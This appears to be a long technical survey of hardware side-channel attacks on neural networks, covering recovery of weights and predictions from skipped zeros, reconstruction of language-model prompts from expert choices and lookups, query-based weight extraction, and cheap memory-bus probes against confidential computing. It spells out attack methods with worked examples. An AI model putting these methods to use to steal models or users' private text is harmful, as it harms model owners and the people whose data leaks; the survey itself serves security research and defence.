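Hua and colleagues could recover an architecture by watching a device operate normally, but the HuffDuff attacker has to choose the inputs. A security camera would be a difficult target if the attacker could only point it at things. Its lens and sensor wouldn't produce one bright pixel surrounded by exact zeros, and software that resizes or rescales the picture might change the zeros. The attacker would need to send data directly to the network. The attacker in *NeuroPlug* can do this as often as necessary and also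 has a precise timer.

The volume measurements must also be precise. Suppose a layer with 64 filters of 3 by 3 reads a one-channel picture, and again 10% of the weights remain and half of those are positive. With no bias, a 1 in the middle of the picture produces about 29 nonzero outputs, and a 1 at the edge about 19. At one byte per value, the difference is only about ten bytes. Memory usually transfers data in blocks of 32 or 64 bytes, so this difference might not change the number of blocks. Repeating the test with different pictures would help, because for some of them the two totals would fall on opposite sides of a block boundary. Traffic from other programs could easily hide such a small change.

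### Regular pruning

Some forms of pruning barely interfere with the 2018 equations. *Silent Until Sparse* (2025) describes a pattern called 2:4, in which the owner removes two of every four weights. Nvidia GPUs have had circuits to speed up such networks since the A100. Half the weights always remain, so an attacker who recognizes the format only has to double the number of stored weights to get the original count. For AlexNet's second layer, 307,200 stored weights would mean 614,400 originally. HuffDuff is useful when the fraction of weights that remains varies from layer to layer.

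Sparsity can also expose information that a dense network would not. Skipped zeros can reveal weights and predictions, and *FeatureBleed* (2026) describes an attack that infers personal details, such as marital status, from differences in run time. The attack worked on Intel processors and Nvidia's A100, and more aggressive use of sparsity strengthened the leak.

### Networks without convolutions

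The boundary effect depends on a filter sliding across a map and overlapping its edge. A fully connected layer has no such filter. Moving a 1 from one input to another changes which weights multiply it, but there is no edge from which to measure a width.

This rules out most of a transformer, because its weights are mainly in matrices that work like fully connected layers. A language model also receives tokens, so an attacker who can only type text can't give it an array containing a single 1. Image transformers commonly start by cutting the picture into separate squares, so each pixel affects only one square, wherever it is.

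An attacker could still use compression timing if a sparse chip compressed a transformer's feature maps at a fixed speed, because the time taken would depend on their uncompressed size. Many transformers use activation functions that are smoother than ReLU and rarely produce exact zeros. Their feature maps would hardly shrink, so the attacker could estimate the size directly from the volume of traffic.

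Shrivastava and Sarangi don't report results for transformers. They argue that physical attacks on large language models would be very hard because there are so many possible designs, and that smaller networks are the main targets. This argument is weak on its own because HuffDuff also starts from an enormous number of possibilities. A stronger reason to doubt that HuffDuff would work on a language model is that language models have no sliding filter.

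## How skipped zeros reveal weights and predictions

When a chip leaves zeros out of its memory traffic, that traffic can reveal information about the network's weights and predictions as well as its architecture. In 2018, Hua and colleagues showed that an attacker who chooses the inputs can recover the relative sizes of a layer's weights by watching for outputs that turn into zeros. In *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns* (2021), Wu, Tiwari and colleagues used similar traffic to guess how a network had classified each picture.

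Many language models have a related weakness because the weights they read depend on the text.

### Finding a weight from a vanishing output

Consider a layer with a single input x, a weight w and a bias b. After ReLU, its output is

- output = max(0, w × x + b)

A chip that skips zeros writes this value only when it is positive. Even with encryption, the attacker can count the values written. As x changes, the output appears or disappears where w × x + b = 0, which is at

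- x = −b / w

Suppose the bias is 0.2 and the weight is −0.5.

| Input x | w × x + b | Output | Values written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.39 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The count drops at x = 0.4, so w/b = −1/0.4 = −2.5. The attacker now knows the ratio of the weight to the bias, but neither number on its own.

The attacker finds the drop with a binary search, testing the middle of the remaining range and keeping the half that contains the drop. Ten runs narrow the range between 0 and 1 to a width of about a thousandth. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the ratios from the 2018 attack as remarkably precise but give no figure.

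The precision depends on how finely the attacker can adjust the input. An ordinary 8-bit pixel has only 256 levels. In the example, the output is positive at level 101 and zero at level 102, so the attacker would learn that the ratio is between about −2.525 and −2.5.

The attack needs an extra step when the weight and the bias are both positive, because no positive input can then make the output zero. The attacker could first use another pixel, whose ratio is already known, to make the output zero. Setting the pixel from the example to 0.8 gives −0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = −0.2, so the chip writes nothing. The attacker then raises the second pixel until the output reappears. If its weight is 0.3, this happens at about 0.67, which gives a ratio of 1.5.

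### From one weight to a whole layer

The attacker can test a filter's weights one at a time by starting in a corner of the picture. With no padding, the filter covers the corner pixel at only one position, where that pixel is multiplied by the filter's corner weight. With a stride of one, the next pixel is multiplied by the corner weight at one filter position and by the adjacent weight at another. The attacker already knows when the corner weight makes an output zero, so any new change must come from the adjacent weight.

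All of the layer's filters process the picture in the same run. If the chip stores each output channel separately, the attacker can tell from the addresses which filter's output became zero. If it mixes the channels, the attacker has to work out which changes belong to the same filter.

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters with 363 weights each. Trying all 256 pixel levels at each of the 363 input positions would take 92,928 runs, which would test every filter at once if the channels were separate. At 100 pictures a second, the runs would take about 15 minutes. By comparison, Mohammadi and colleagues report that *BarraCUDA*, an attack that recovers weights from a small Nvidia GPU's radio emissions, needed about 15 million recordings over ten days.

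This estimate assumes perfect counts. Skipping one zero output removes only a few bytes, which may not change the number of blocks that cross the memory bus. The attacker could enlarge the effect by repeating the test pixel across the picture, with copies far enough apart that the filter never covers two at once. A weight that makes one output zero would then make dozens zero. The attacker would still need the corner test to identify the weight.

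### Absolute values and deeper layers

To turn the ratios into actual weights, the attacker needs a second measurement that fixes the scale. This would be possible on a chip with an adjustable threshold that drops every value at or below some level t, not just those at or below zero. The output then vanishes at x = (t − b)/w. In the example, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 moves the drop from 0.4 to 0.2, so

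- w = (0.1 − 0) / (0.2 − 0.4) = −0.5

and the bias must be 0.2.

An attacker who only wants a working copy may not need the scale. Doubling a filter's weights and bias doubles its output. Halving the weights that the next layer applies to that output cancels the change, so the network gives the same answers.

Deeper layers are harder to attack because the attacker can't set their inputs directly. A single bright pixel can change many channels of the first layer's output, so an output that becomes zero in the second layer gives one equation with many unknown weights. Each filter in AlexNet's second layer has 2,400 weights, so solving for them would take at least 2,400 different equations. Pooling also removes some of the evidence, because a pooled value becomes zero only when every value in its window does.

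The attacker must also calculate the second layer's input from the recovered first layer, so any errors in the first layer carry over to the second. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the same problem in attacks based on power consumption, where small errors in early layers can greatly reduce the accuracy of the copy.

### Guessing how the network classified a picture

Dynamic pruning skips different calculations for each picture, unlike the permanent removal of weights. The simplest form skips the zeros that ReLU produces. Other methods use a small extra network to choose which whole channels to skip. Wu and colleagues cite one such method that cuts the calculations in VGG by a factor of five or more.

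Pictures of the same kind tend to activate the same channels, so the pattern of skipped work reveals something about the prediction. For ReLU, Wu and colleagues counted the nonzero values in each channel of each layer. An attacker could infer these counts from the number of memory accesses. The version of AlexNet described earlier has 1,376 channels in its convolutional layers, so each picture would produce 1,376 counts. For the other method, they recorded only whether the network skipped each channel.

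The attacker needs a copy of the trained network, so the main targets are public models that process private pictures. The attacker runs their own pictures through the copy, then trains a second, simpler model to predict the copy's answer from the memory traffic. The copy's answers serve as the labels, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand. Wu and colleagues took the attacker's pictures from the standard test collections and kept some back for testing. They avoided the pictures used to train the victim network.

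The table shows how often the attacker's first guess matched the victim's prediction. In the "grouped" tests, the attacker could count only how many blocks of eight values (16 for ResNet-18) contained at least one nonzero value.

| Victim network | Pictures | Chance | Exact counts | Grouped counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.1% | 24.4% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 77.4% | 51.5% |
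| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 1% | 64.1% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 1% | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| CifarNet, skipping whole channels | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 61.6% | not given |

The AlexNet result is the lowest, but with 1,000 categories it is more than 200 times better than chance. The correct answer for AlexNet was among the attacker's first five guesses 46.7% of the time. The attacker used decision trees for ResNet-18 and a small neural network for ResNet-20, so the table doesn't show which of the two victims leaks more.

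The grouped counts imitate memory that moves several values at once. They reduced accuracy considerably but left it far above chance, so this leak doesn't depend on exact counts the way the weight attack does. However, Wu and colleagues tested the attack in simulations and left open whether it would work on a real system.

### Secrets that the attacker can measure only once

A network's weights stay the same from one run to the next, so an attacker can repeat a measurement and average out the noise. If other programs randomly change a count by about ten, averaging 100 runs reduces the typical error to about one. But a user may submit a picture only once, in which case the attacker has to infer the prediction from a single run and can't average out the noise.

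But this attacker has some advantages. Many channels carry information about the same prediction, so errors in a few counts may not matter. The attacker can do all the training on the copy in advance, and each new picture leaks another prediction.

Zero skipping can also change the run time, which an attacker may be able to measure without seeing any addresses. *SparseLeakyNets* (Maji, Lee and Chandrakasan, 2024) used timing to predict the classifications of small embedded networks. The earlier *Leaky Nets* (2021) reconstructed handwritten digits from the time a chip spent on each input value. This works for digits because most of their pixels are either blank or ink, but not for ordinary photographs. When an input value was zero, the chip didn't fetch the corresponding weights from memory. If those weights were in off-chip memory, someone watching the bus could see directly that the reads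 were missing.

*FeatureBleed* describes a remote version, in which the attacker sends a query about a person and measures how long the service takes to answer. The service looks up private information about that person and feeds it into the network, where it affects the number of zeros. The attacker identified which of ten surgical procedures a patient had undergone with about 61% accuracy on Intel processors and 70% on an Nvidia A100. The patient's record stays the same between queries, so the attacker could repeat the measurement.

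Intel and Nvidia confirmed the findings and recommended software defenses. Delaying every answer until the longest possible run time had passed would slow the service by 7% on average. This would hide the differences in response time, but someone watching the memory bus could still see when the reads stopped.

### Which experts a language model reads

Many current language models use a design called a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, chooses six of 64 experts in each of 26 layers. Each expert has about 8.65 million weights, or 17 megabytes at two bytes per weight. If the experts are in off-chip memory, an observer could easily tell from the addresses which ones the chip reads.

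*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the choice of experts reveals less about the prompt than about the response. The model processes the whole prompt together and runs each expert on all the tokens assigned to it. An observer can use each expert's running time to estimate how many tokens it received, but can't tell which ones. The model writes its response one token at a time, so the observer can see the experts chosen for each token.

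Even the totals for a prompt can reveal private information. Ding and colleagues used these totals to identify which of 116 illnesses a health-related prompt mentioned. They were right 99.9% of the time when the prompts followed a known template and 56.5% of the time for short free-form prompts. Random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time.

The attack recovered 93.6% of response tokens from exact records of the chosen experts. It recovered 92.8% on a CPU and 82.5% on a GPU when the records came from software attacks on the same machine. Some errors hardly changed the meaning, such as "home" for "house". But one recovered answer contained the year 1989 instead of 1999, probably because similar tokens, including different digits, tend to use similar experts. Accuracy fell when the attacker trained on text about a different subject.

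*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) improved the reconstruction by considering neighboring tokens together. The target model, gpt-oss-20b, chooses four of 32 experts for each token in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so each layer can reveal at most about 15 bits, and all the layers together at most 363. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 201,088 takes only about 18 bits. The real choices are far from independent, but they still reveal a lot about the text.

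After training on 100 million tokens, Nuriyev and Kulp's program recovered 91.2% of tokens in passages of 32 tokens. A program that considered each token separately recovered 63.1%. They assumed that the attacker already knew which experts processed each token in all 24 layers, and they didn't test long passages systematically.

Those records would be much harder to obtain from a busy server than from a machine that serves one person at a time, because a busy server processes several users' tokens together. If it handles 32 tokens at once and each token uses six of 64 experts at random, the chip would read about 96% of the experts in every layer, and the observer would learn little from which ones it read.

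### Neurons, lookup tables and caches

Zero skipping can also reveal text in language models without experts. *SparSEEty* targets models that skip the weights of inactive neurons. In the models it covers, each neuron was active for between 1.5% and 26% of tokens on average. The attacker uses a copy of the model to list the most likely next words, then tests each word until one activates the same neurons as the victim's text.

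Watching 100 neurons in the first layer was enough to reconstruct prompts and responses almost perfectly. The researchers observed the neurons through page faults, which the host's software can trigger when a program uses a particular part of memory. They mention address bus probing as another possible method but didn't test it. The attack depends on ReLU or a similar rule that produces many zeros.

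Memory addresses can reveal the tokens in a language model's prompt even if the hardware doesn't skip zeros. The model begins by looking up each token in an embedding table, which has one row of numbers per token, so the address of the row identifies the token. If the model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and each row takes up 8 kilobytes, the table occupies about a gigabyte, which is too large for most processor caches. An observer of the memory bus would therefore see many of the lookups. The order of the tokens is harder to recover because the model looks them up in parallel.

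*I Know What You Said* (2025) describes an attack that detects these lookups through the processor's cache. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), the reconstructed prompts and responses had average similarity scores of 98.7% and 98.0%. These scores measure similarity in meaning, not the percentage of correct words.

The software that converts text to tokens and back also uses lookup tables. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs responses from the conversion of tokens back to text, and *OTRO* (2026) proposes an oblivious lookup to protect the conversion of text to tokens. These tables are much smaller than an embedding table and may stay in the processor's cache, so few lookups might reach the memory bus. Someone running code on the same processor could still detect them.

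Language models also store intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache, which can grow to many gigabytes. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) warns that services often move this cache outside the protected part of the system without encrypting it. Encryption would hide the contents but not the amount of data. If a model stores 128 kilobytes per token and reads 256 megabytes from the cache, an observer can infer that the conversation is about 2,000 tokens long. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers haven't systematically studied what else KV cache access patterns reveal in systems protected by confidential computing.

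## What knowing the architecture gives an attacker

Most of the attacks described so far recover a network's architecture but not its weights. An architecture can't classify a picture or answer a question without weights, but knowing it can help an attacker fool the victim network, train a copy of it or calculate its weights. A competitor may also want to know how a company designed its model.

The best evidence that knowing the architecture helps an attacker comes from attempts to fool the network. Hu and colleagues succeeded in 75.9% of attempts when they used architectures recovered by DeepSniffer, 43% when they used other networks from the victim's family, and at most 25.5% when they used unrelated architectures. For training a copy of the network, the attacker's data seems to matter more than the architecture.

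### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a network give a wrong answer. If the input is a picture, the change is usually too small for a person to notice. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is harder because the network must give a particular wrong answer.

An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each pixel affects the network's answer and adjust the pixels to change it. An attacker without them can train a substitute model, create adversarial examples against it, and try them on the victim. This often works because different networks trained for the same task can share weaknesses. Earlier studies found that it works better when the substitute and the victim belong to the same family of networks.

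Hu and colleagues attempted targeted attacks on ResNet-18 using 100 pictures from each of ten randomly chosen ImageNet categories. They made each adversarial picture with four substitute networks, since a picture that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They then compared different groups of substitutes.

| Substitute models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet and DenseNet | 14.6% |
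| Four VGG networks | 18.1% |
| Four DenseNet networks | 25.5% |
| ResNet-34, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 | 43% |
| Four networks based on the recovered architecture | 75.9% |

Switching from the best unrelated family to the ResNets added 17.5 percentage points, and switching to the recovered architecture added another 32.9. This seems to suggest that the detailed structure matters more than the family, but the ResNet group left out ResNet-18 itself, and only one of its four models, ResNet-34, uses the same kind of block as the victim. The other three use blocks with three convolutions instead of two.

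ResNet-18 is a standard design, so an attacker could easily have included it in a list of guesses. That attacker might have done as well as DeepSniffer, or better, because one of the substitutes would have had exactly the right architecture. The experiment shows that a close match helps a lot, but it doesn't show how much memory traffic adds to a good guess. A victim model with an unusual design would have been a better test of that.

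In a second test, Hu and colleagues tried to make the victim misclassify pictures of one particular category as another. The recovered architecture again had the highest success rate. Groups of four substitutes picked at random succeeded 17% of the time on average, and the best group succeeded 34% of the time. Every group that did better than 20% included a ResNet.

The recovered architecture didn't have to be exact, since all four versions differed slightly from the victim's. An attacker with a list of candidates, such as the 40 to 70 that HuffDuff typically leaves for a pruned network, may not need to identify the real one. They could train several and use them together.

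The main experiment used 1,000 pictures, so chance is unlikely to explain such large differences, but it tested only one victim model. That model classified ImageNet pictures, which are easy to obtain for training substitutes. In the preprint, Hu and colleagues note that for this last step the attacker must be able to submit chosen inputs and see the results, as well as listen to the memory bus.

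### Training a copy

An attacker who knows only the architecture still has to train the copy's weights, about 11.7 million of them for ResNet-18. This requires suitable pictures labelled with either the correct answers or the victim model's answers. Hermes avoids this step because it copies the weights themselves.

Researchers judge a copy by its accuracy, or how often it is right, and its fidelity, or how often it agrees with the victim model, including when the victim is wrong. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) measured both in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They tried to copy three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, using 180 combinations of the copy's architecture, the data, the number of queries and the method of choosing them. The attacker saw only the victim's top answer for each picture.

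The table shows results for a ResNet-34 victim with 93.6% accuracy. The attacker queried the victim with images from its training set.

| Substitute | Accuracy, 1,000 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 queries | Accuracy, 45,000 queries | Fidelity, 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 50.4% | 51.0% | 90.5% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.3% | 82.5% | 95.3% | 93.4% |
| ResNet-34 (same architecture) | 79.4% | 78.7% | 96.7% | 93.5% |

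With 45,000 queries, the matching architecture's fidelity was only 0.1 points higher than ResNet-18's. With 1,000 queries, it did worse, probably because a larger network needs more data. SimpleNet's low scores don't show the effect of architecture alone, because it was trained from scratch while both ResNet substitutes started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The pretraining may also explain how the ResNet copies became more accurate than the victim.

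The choice of pictures made a larger difference. For the same victim, ResNet-18 copies made with 45,000 queries had a fidelity of 93.4% with the victim's own training set and 89.6% with CINIC-10, a harder set of similar pictures. With AI-generated pictures, fidelity fell to 77.3%. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose an architecture that suits the available data rather than match the victim's.

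Even with a matching architecture and 45,000 of the original pictures, training did not produce an exact copy. Across the three victims, the substitutes reproduced 95% to 98% of the victim's correct answers but only 21% to 51% of its mistakes.

These results don't necessarily conflict with DeepSniffer's. A copy needs to classify ordinary pictures correctly, and networks with different structures can do that. Adversarial examples depend on how a network responds to tiny, unnatural changes, and two equally accurate networks may respond differently. So an attacker who wants to fool the victim probably has more reason to match its structure than one who wants a free classifier.

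For a large language model, training is a much greater obstacle. Adnan Siraj Rakin puts the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million in *Spilling the Neural Tea*, an April 2026 post on the ACM SIGARCH blog Computer Architecture Today. A thief who had only the architecture would still have to pay most of the cost of training. Rakin, who also worked on DeepSteal, notes that side-channel attacks often rely on part of the training data to make up for missing weights, which may be unrealistic when the owner keeps that data private.

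### Calculating the weights from queries

Some attackers try to calculate the weights from the network's answers instead of training new ones. The usual method works on networks that use ReLU. When a neuron's weighted sum crosses zero, the neuron switches on or off, and the slope of the network's output changes suddenly.

Suppose that a network has two inputs, a and b, and that near some point its output is

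- output = 5a + b + max(0, 2a + 6b − 4)

The last term comes from one neuron, and 5a + b is the combined effect of all the others. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, the neuron is about to switch on. From there, the output changes at a rate of 5 as the attacker lowers a and 7 as they raise it. The difference, 2, is the neuron's weight for a, because the other neurons contribute 5 to both rates. For b, the rates are 1 and 7, so the weight is 6.

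The attacker can measure this change in slope with three queries:

- change in slope = [f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε

where f is the network's output, x is the switching point, Δ is the direction of the change and ε is a small step. In a deeper network, later layers multiply the result by an unknown factor, so the attacker learns only that the two weights have a ratio of 1 to 3. A separate step determines whether the neuron switches on or off in a given direction.

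Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way. To do this, they need to know how many neurons the first layer has. A search for switching points finds neurons from every layer, so the attacker groups the measurements that seem to come from the same neuron. Neurons in the current layer tend to produce the largest groups. An attacker who knows that the layer has 64 neurons can keep the 64 largest groups.

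Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* that almost all published attacks of this kind assume the attacker knows the architecture. They removed this assumption for small, fully connected networks by trying one neuron, then two, and so on. If the guess is too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each neuron that doesn't exist. A guess of 22 for a layer with 20 neurons would produce two zeros. They also developed a faster test for networks whose layers don't get wider.

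With the faster test, not knowing the architecture added little time. Extracting a network with 80 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons took 40.0 seconds when the attacker knew the architecture and 58.6 seconds otherwise. The slower test took 292.7 seconds. The largest network in the published results had 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Extracting its architecture and roughly 55,000 weights took 44 minutes and about 8.4 million queries, or around 150 queries per weight.

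For networks this small, stealing the architecture from memory traffic might save an attacker a few minutes. It could matter more for convolutional networks and other complex designs, but Shen and colleagues have not yet extended their method to those.

Depth also limits these attacks. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that earlier work had recovered at most three layers, and that one attempt on a fourth hidden layer had failed after more than 36 hours. Its improved method reached the fourth layer of a network with eight neurons per layer. The task is harder still when a service returns only a label, without scores. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes a fast way to recover the relative weights of small digit classifiers in this setting, but the existing method for finding the signs got some of them wrong in the deeper layers.

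State-of-the-art attacks on transformers extract a single block, which consists of an attention layer and a feed-forward network. A language model is a stack of such blocks, often dozens of them. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, extracted a block with 1,049,088 weights and other trained values. They needed fewer than half as many queries as weights, partly because each query returned 256 numbers. The copy's outputs were within 1% of the original's, even when the original used 16-bit numbers.

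A model with 70 billion weights is about 67,000 times larger than that block. The attacker in this experiment could also feed any numbers directly into the block and read its complete output for the last token. A chatbot customer can only send text, which passes through every block before an answer comes back. Zheng and colleagues cite another November 2026 attack that covers several blocks, but it targets small artificial models and requires extremely precise outputs for every token.

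Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the type of feed-forward network, the widths and the number of attention heads. Memory traffic could reveal the widths, but the number of heads would be harder to find.

Physical attacks on weights also depend on the architecture, because the attacker has to know where each recovered number belongs. In the post on Computer Architecture Today, Rakin argues that recovering weights isn't useful without the architecture, and that no existing side channel can reliably recover them at the scale of a language model. Rakin suggests that attackers aim for coarser information, such as how many weights are zero or how many bits each one uses, and use it to help train a copy.

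### What a rival could learn about a language model

A few dimensions are enough to estimate a language model's size. In the standard transformer design, each layer has about 12 × width² weights, four parts in attention and eight in the feed-forward network. The total is therefore

- weights ≈ 12 × layers × width²

OpenAI published the dimensions of GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The formula gives 174 billion weights, close to the official 175 billion.

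A model's size largely determines what it costs to run, since producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each weight the model uses. A rival who knows the size could estimate this cost, compare it with the company's prices, and judge whether a low price comes from an efficient design or from selling at a loss.

For a mixture of experts, the rival would also need the expert layout. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, whose design is public, has about 14.4 billion weights in the experts that its router chooses from, but each token uses only about 1.35 billion of them. If a developer had kept such a layout secret, a rival who learned it would see how the model could be large yet need relatively little computation per token. The rival might also avoid some expensive experiments by knowing which design the developer had chosen. The layout would not reveal the training data or methods, which may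 matter more to the model's quality.

Attackers can get some of this information without physical access to the hardware. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the width of several OpenAI models through the company's public interface. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that the last layer takes a relatively short list of numbers, whose length equals the model's width, and turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

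Suppose a model has a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens. Each response gives the attacker five scores, which are always a mixture of the same two patterns. Once the attacker has two responses that aren't multiples of each other, they can write any further response as a combination of those two, so the width must be two. In general, the width equals the rank of the matrix formed by the responses, which is the number of independent patterns in them. For a real model with a width of 4,096, the attacker would need somewhat more than 4,096 responses.

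Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to confirm that OpenAI's older models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered most of the information in the last layer's weights. They found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo too, but OpenAI asked them not to publish it, which suggests that the company thought the width alone was worth protecting.

The attack relied on logit bias, a feature that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) reports that major providers have since removed or restricted this feature. The paper presents a method that needs less access and estimates not only the width but also the number of layers and the total number of weights. Many interfaces still reveal some scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI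 models return scores for the 20 most likely tokens. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changing the scores slightly so that an attacker can't measure the rank.

A rival who only wants a model's width or approximate size therefore has little reason to put a probe in a data center. Memory traffic would be more useful for details these methods don't recover, such as the number and size of the model's experts and how many of them process each token.

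### How many architectures are secret

Many architectures are already public, because companies that release a model's weights normally release its architecture too. A rival looking for a good design can study Llama, DeepSeek or gpt-oss for free. Rakin observes that most practical applications use some version of an existing model, in which case the attacker only has to recognize which one.

Recognizing a known model can be more useful to an attacker than recovering an unknown design, because it may also provide the weights. Companies often fine-tune a public model, meaning they train it further for their own purpose. *Decepticon*, by Al Rafi, Feng and colleagues, describes an attack on such products that begins by identifying the original model. The attacker can then download that model and use it as a substitute, without training one from scratch. If the company used a public model unchanged,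 the attacker has the exact weights and can create adversarial examples directly.

Identifying the model also helps an attacker target its users. Programs that reconstruct text from a language model's choice of experts are trained on records of the same model, so the attacker must first know which model the server is running.

Stealing the architecture itself matters most when a company has developed an unusual design and kept it secret. Unusual designs can also be harder to recover, as DeepSniffer's results for NASNet showed.

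## Probing server memory with low-cost devices, 2025 and 2026

DeepSniffer and the 2018 attack on accelerators both depend on a record of memory traffic, but neither team collected that record with an outside probe. In four attacks in 2025 and 2026 (WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop), researchers attached homemade devices to the memory wires of commercial servers. The devices cost about $50 to $1,000, far less than a commercial analyzer.

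These researchers attacked confidential computing, a hardware protection meant to keep a customer's data secret from the operator of the machine. They weren't trying to steal neural networks, and none of them reconstructed one. But their results show that an attacker on a small budget can reach server memory, and suggest an easier way to steal a model than working out its architecture from traffic.

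| Attack | Memory | Cost | What the device does | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | about $1,000 | watches | an Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | under $50 | redirects reads and writes | protected data on Intel, false attestation on AMD |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | under $1,000 | watches | Intel attestation keys, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
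| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | discards writes | protected data and false attestation on Intel |

### Encryption and attestation

Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a server with others. All three encrypt the protected data before writing it to memory, so the server operator's software can't read it.

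A remote customer also needs evidence that the protection is on. The processor provides this through attestation, a signed report on the software it has started. The customer checks the signature and sends secret data only if the report is valid. Someone who steals the signing key can forge reports that pass this check.

### Equal data gives equal ciphertext

Server processors use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext (encrypted data). The invented example below shows what an observer could learn from this.

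| Time | Address | Value stored | Ciphertext on the wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0 | K7 |
| 2 | 500 | 1 | R2 |
| 3 | 500 | 0 | K7 |
| 4 | 501 | 0 | M9 |

The observer can tell that address 500 held the same value at times 1 and 3. If the observer can also make the program store a known value there, they learn that K7 means 0. The ciphertext at address 501 differs because the encryption depends on the address, so the observer needs a separate dictionary for each address.

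WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used such a dictionary against SGX. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the researchers wrote known values, recorded the resulting ciphertexts and used the matches to recover an attestation key. Their interposer only copied the signals. They had to slow the memory to 1,333 million transfers a second so that their logic analyzer, which records digital signals, could keep up.

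A dictionary works only when there are few possible values. The signing programs in these attacks process a secret number a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to select an entry from a small table. With four bits, the table has only 16 entries. An attacker who has the ciphertext of each entry can see which one the program selected and recover the secret number piece by piece.

A network's weights are much harder to recover this way. Memory encryption works on 16-byte blocks, each of which holds eight two-byte weights. A block could therefore contain any of 2¹²⁸ values, far too many to list in a dictionary.

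Feature maps might leak a little more. ReLU produces many zeros, and a block of eight zeros at a given address always has the same ciphertext. If 90% of the values were zero, scattered at random, about 43% of the blocks would contain only zeros. An observer who saw the same ciphertext recur at an address for different pictures could guess that it meant zeros, so even a chip that doesn't skip zeros might reveal where they are. Nobody has tested this on a network, and the attacker would have to record the data wires as well as the addresses.

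### Old data accepted as current

Server memory encryption also lacks freshness, meaning that the processor can't check whether it is reading the latest version of its data. Suppose that a memory location records whether a user has access:

| Time | What happens | What the memory holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the processor writes "allowed" | encrypted "allowed" |
| 2 | the processor writes "denied", but a device on the wires discards the write | encrypted "allowed" |
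| 3 | the processor reads the location | encrypted "allowed" |

At time 3, the old data decrypts correctly because the processor encrypted it with the right key for the right address, so the attacker has changed the program's behavior without knowing the key.

Battering RAM exploits this weakness on DDR4. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a device that can make two addresses point to the same memory location. The attacker can then save ciphertext from a protected program and put it back later, or make another program read it. Servers check for duplicate addresses when they start, so the device behaves normally until the check ends.

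On SGX, the researchers moved a victim's ciphertext into an enclave they controlled, where the processor decrypted it for them. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they replayed the encrypted launch record of a legitimate virtual machine while starting a different one, which then passed attestation. The attacker must be able to start enclaves and virtual machines on the server, as its operator can. KU Leuven describes the required physical access as limited, and the device doesn't require a separate analyzer.

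### TEE.fail

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, while TDX servers use DDR5. In October 2025, a team that included several WireTap researchers published TEE.fail, which reads DDR5 traffic. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *Poster: TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could build the equipment with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The team used an outdated logic analyzer that was not made for DDR5, and The Hacker News reports that such equipment required a slower memory bus.

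Although the device only monitors memory traffic, the attacker needs extensive control of the server's software. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX. Each DDR5 module has two channels, so eight modules have 16, and the researchers could observe only one. They worked out how the processor distributes addresses among the channels, then changed the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, to place the data they wanted on the channel they were observing.

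They also repeatedly flushed the processor's cache to force that data out to memory. They used their control of the operating system to run the protected program in small steps, so that the analyzer started recording at the right moment.

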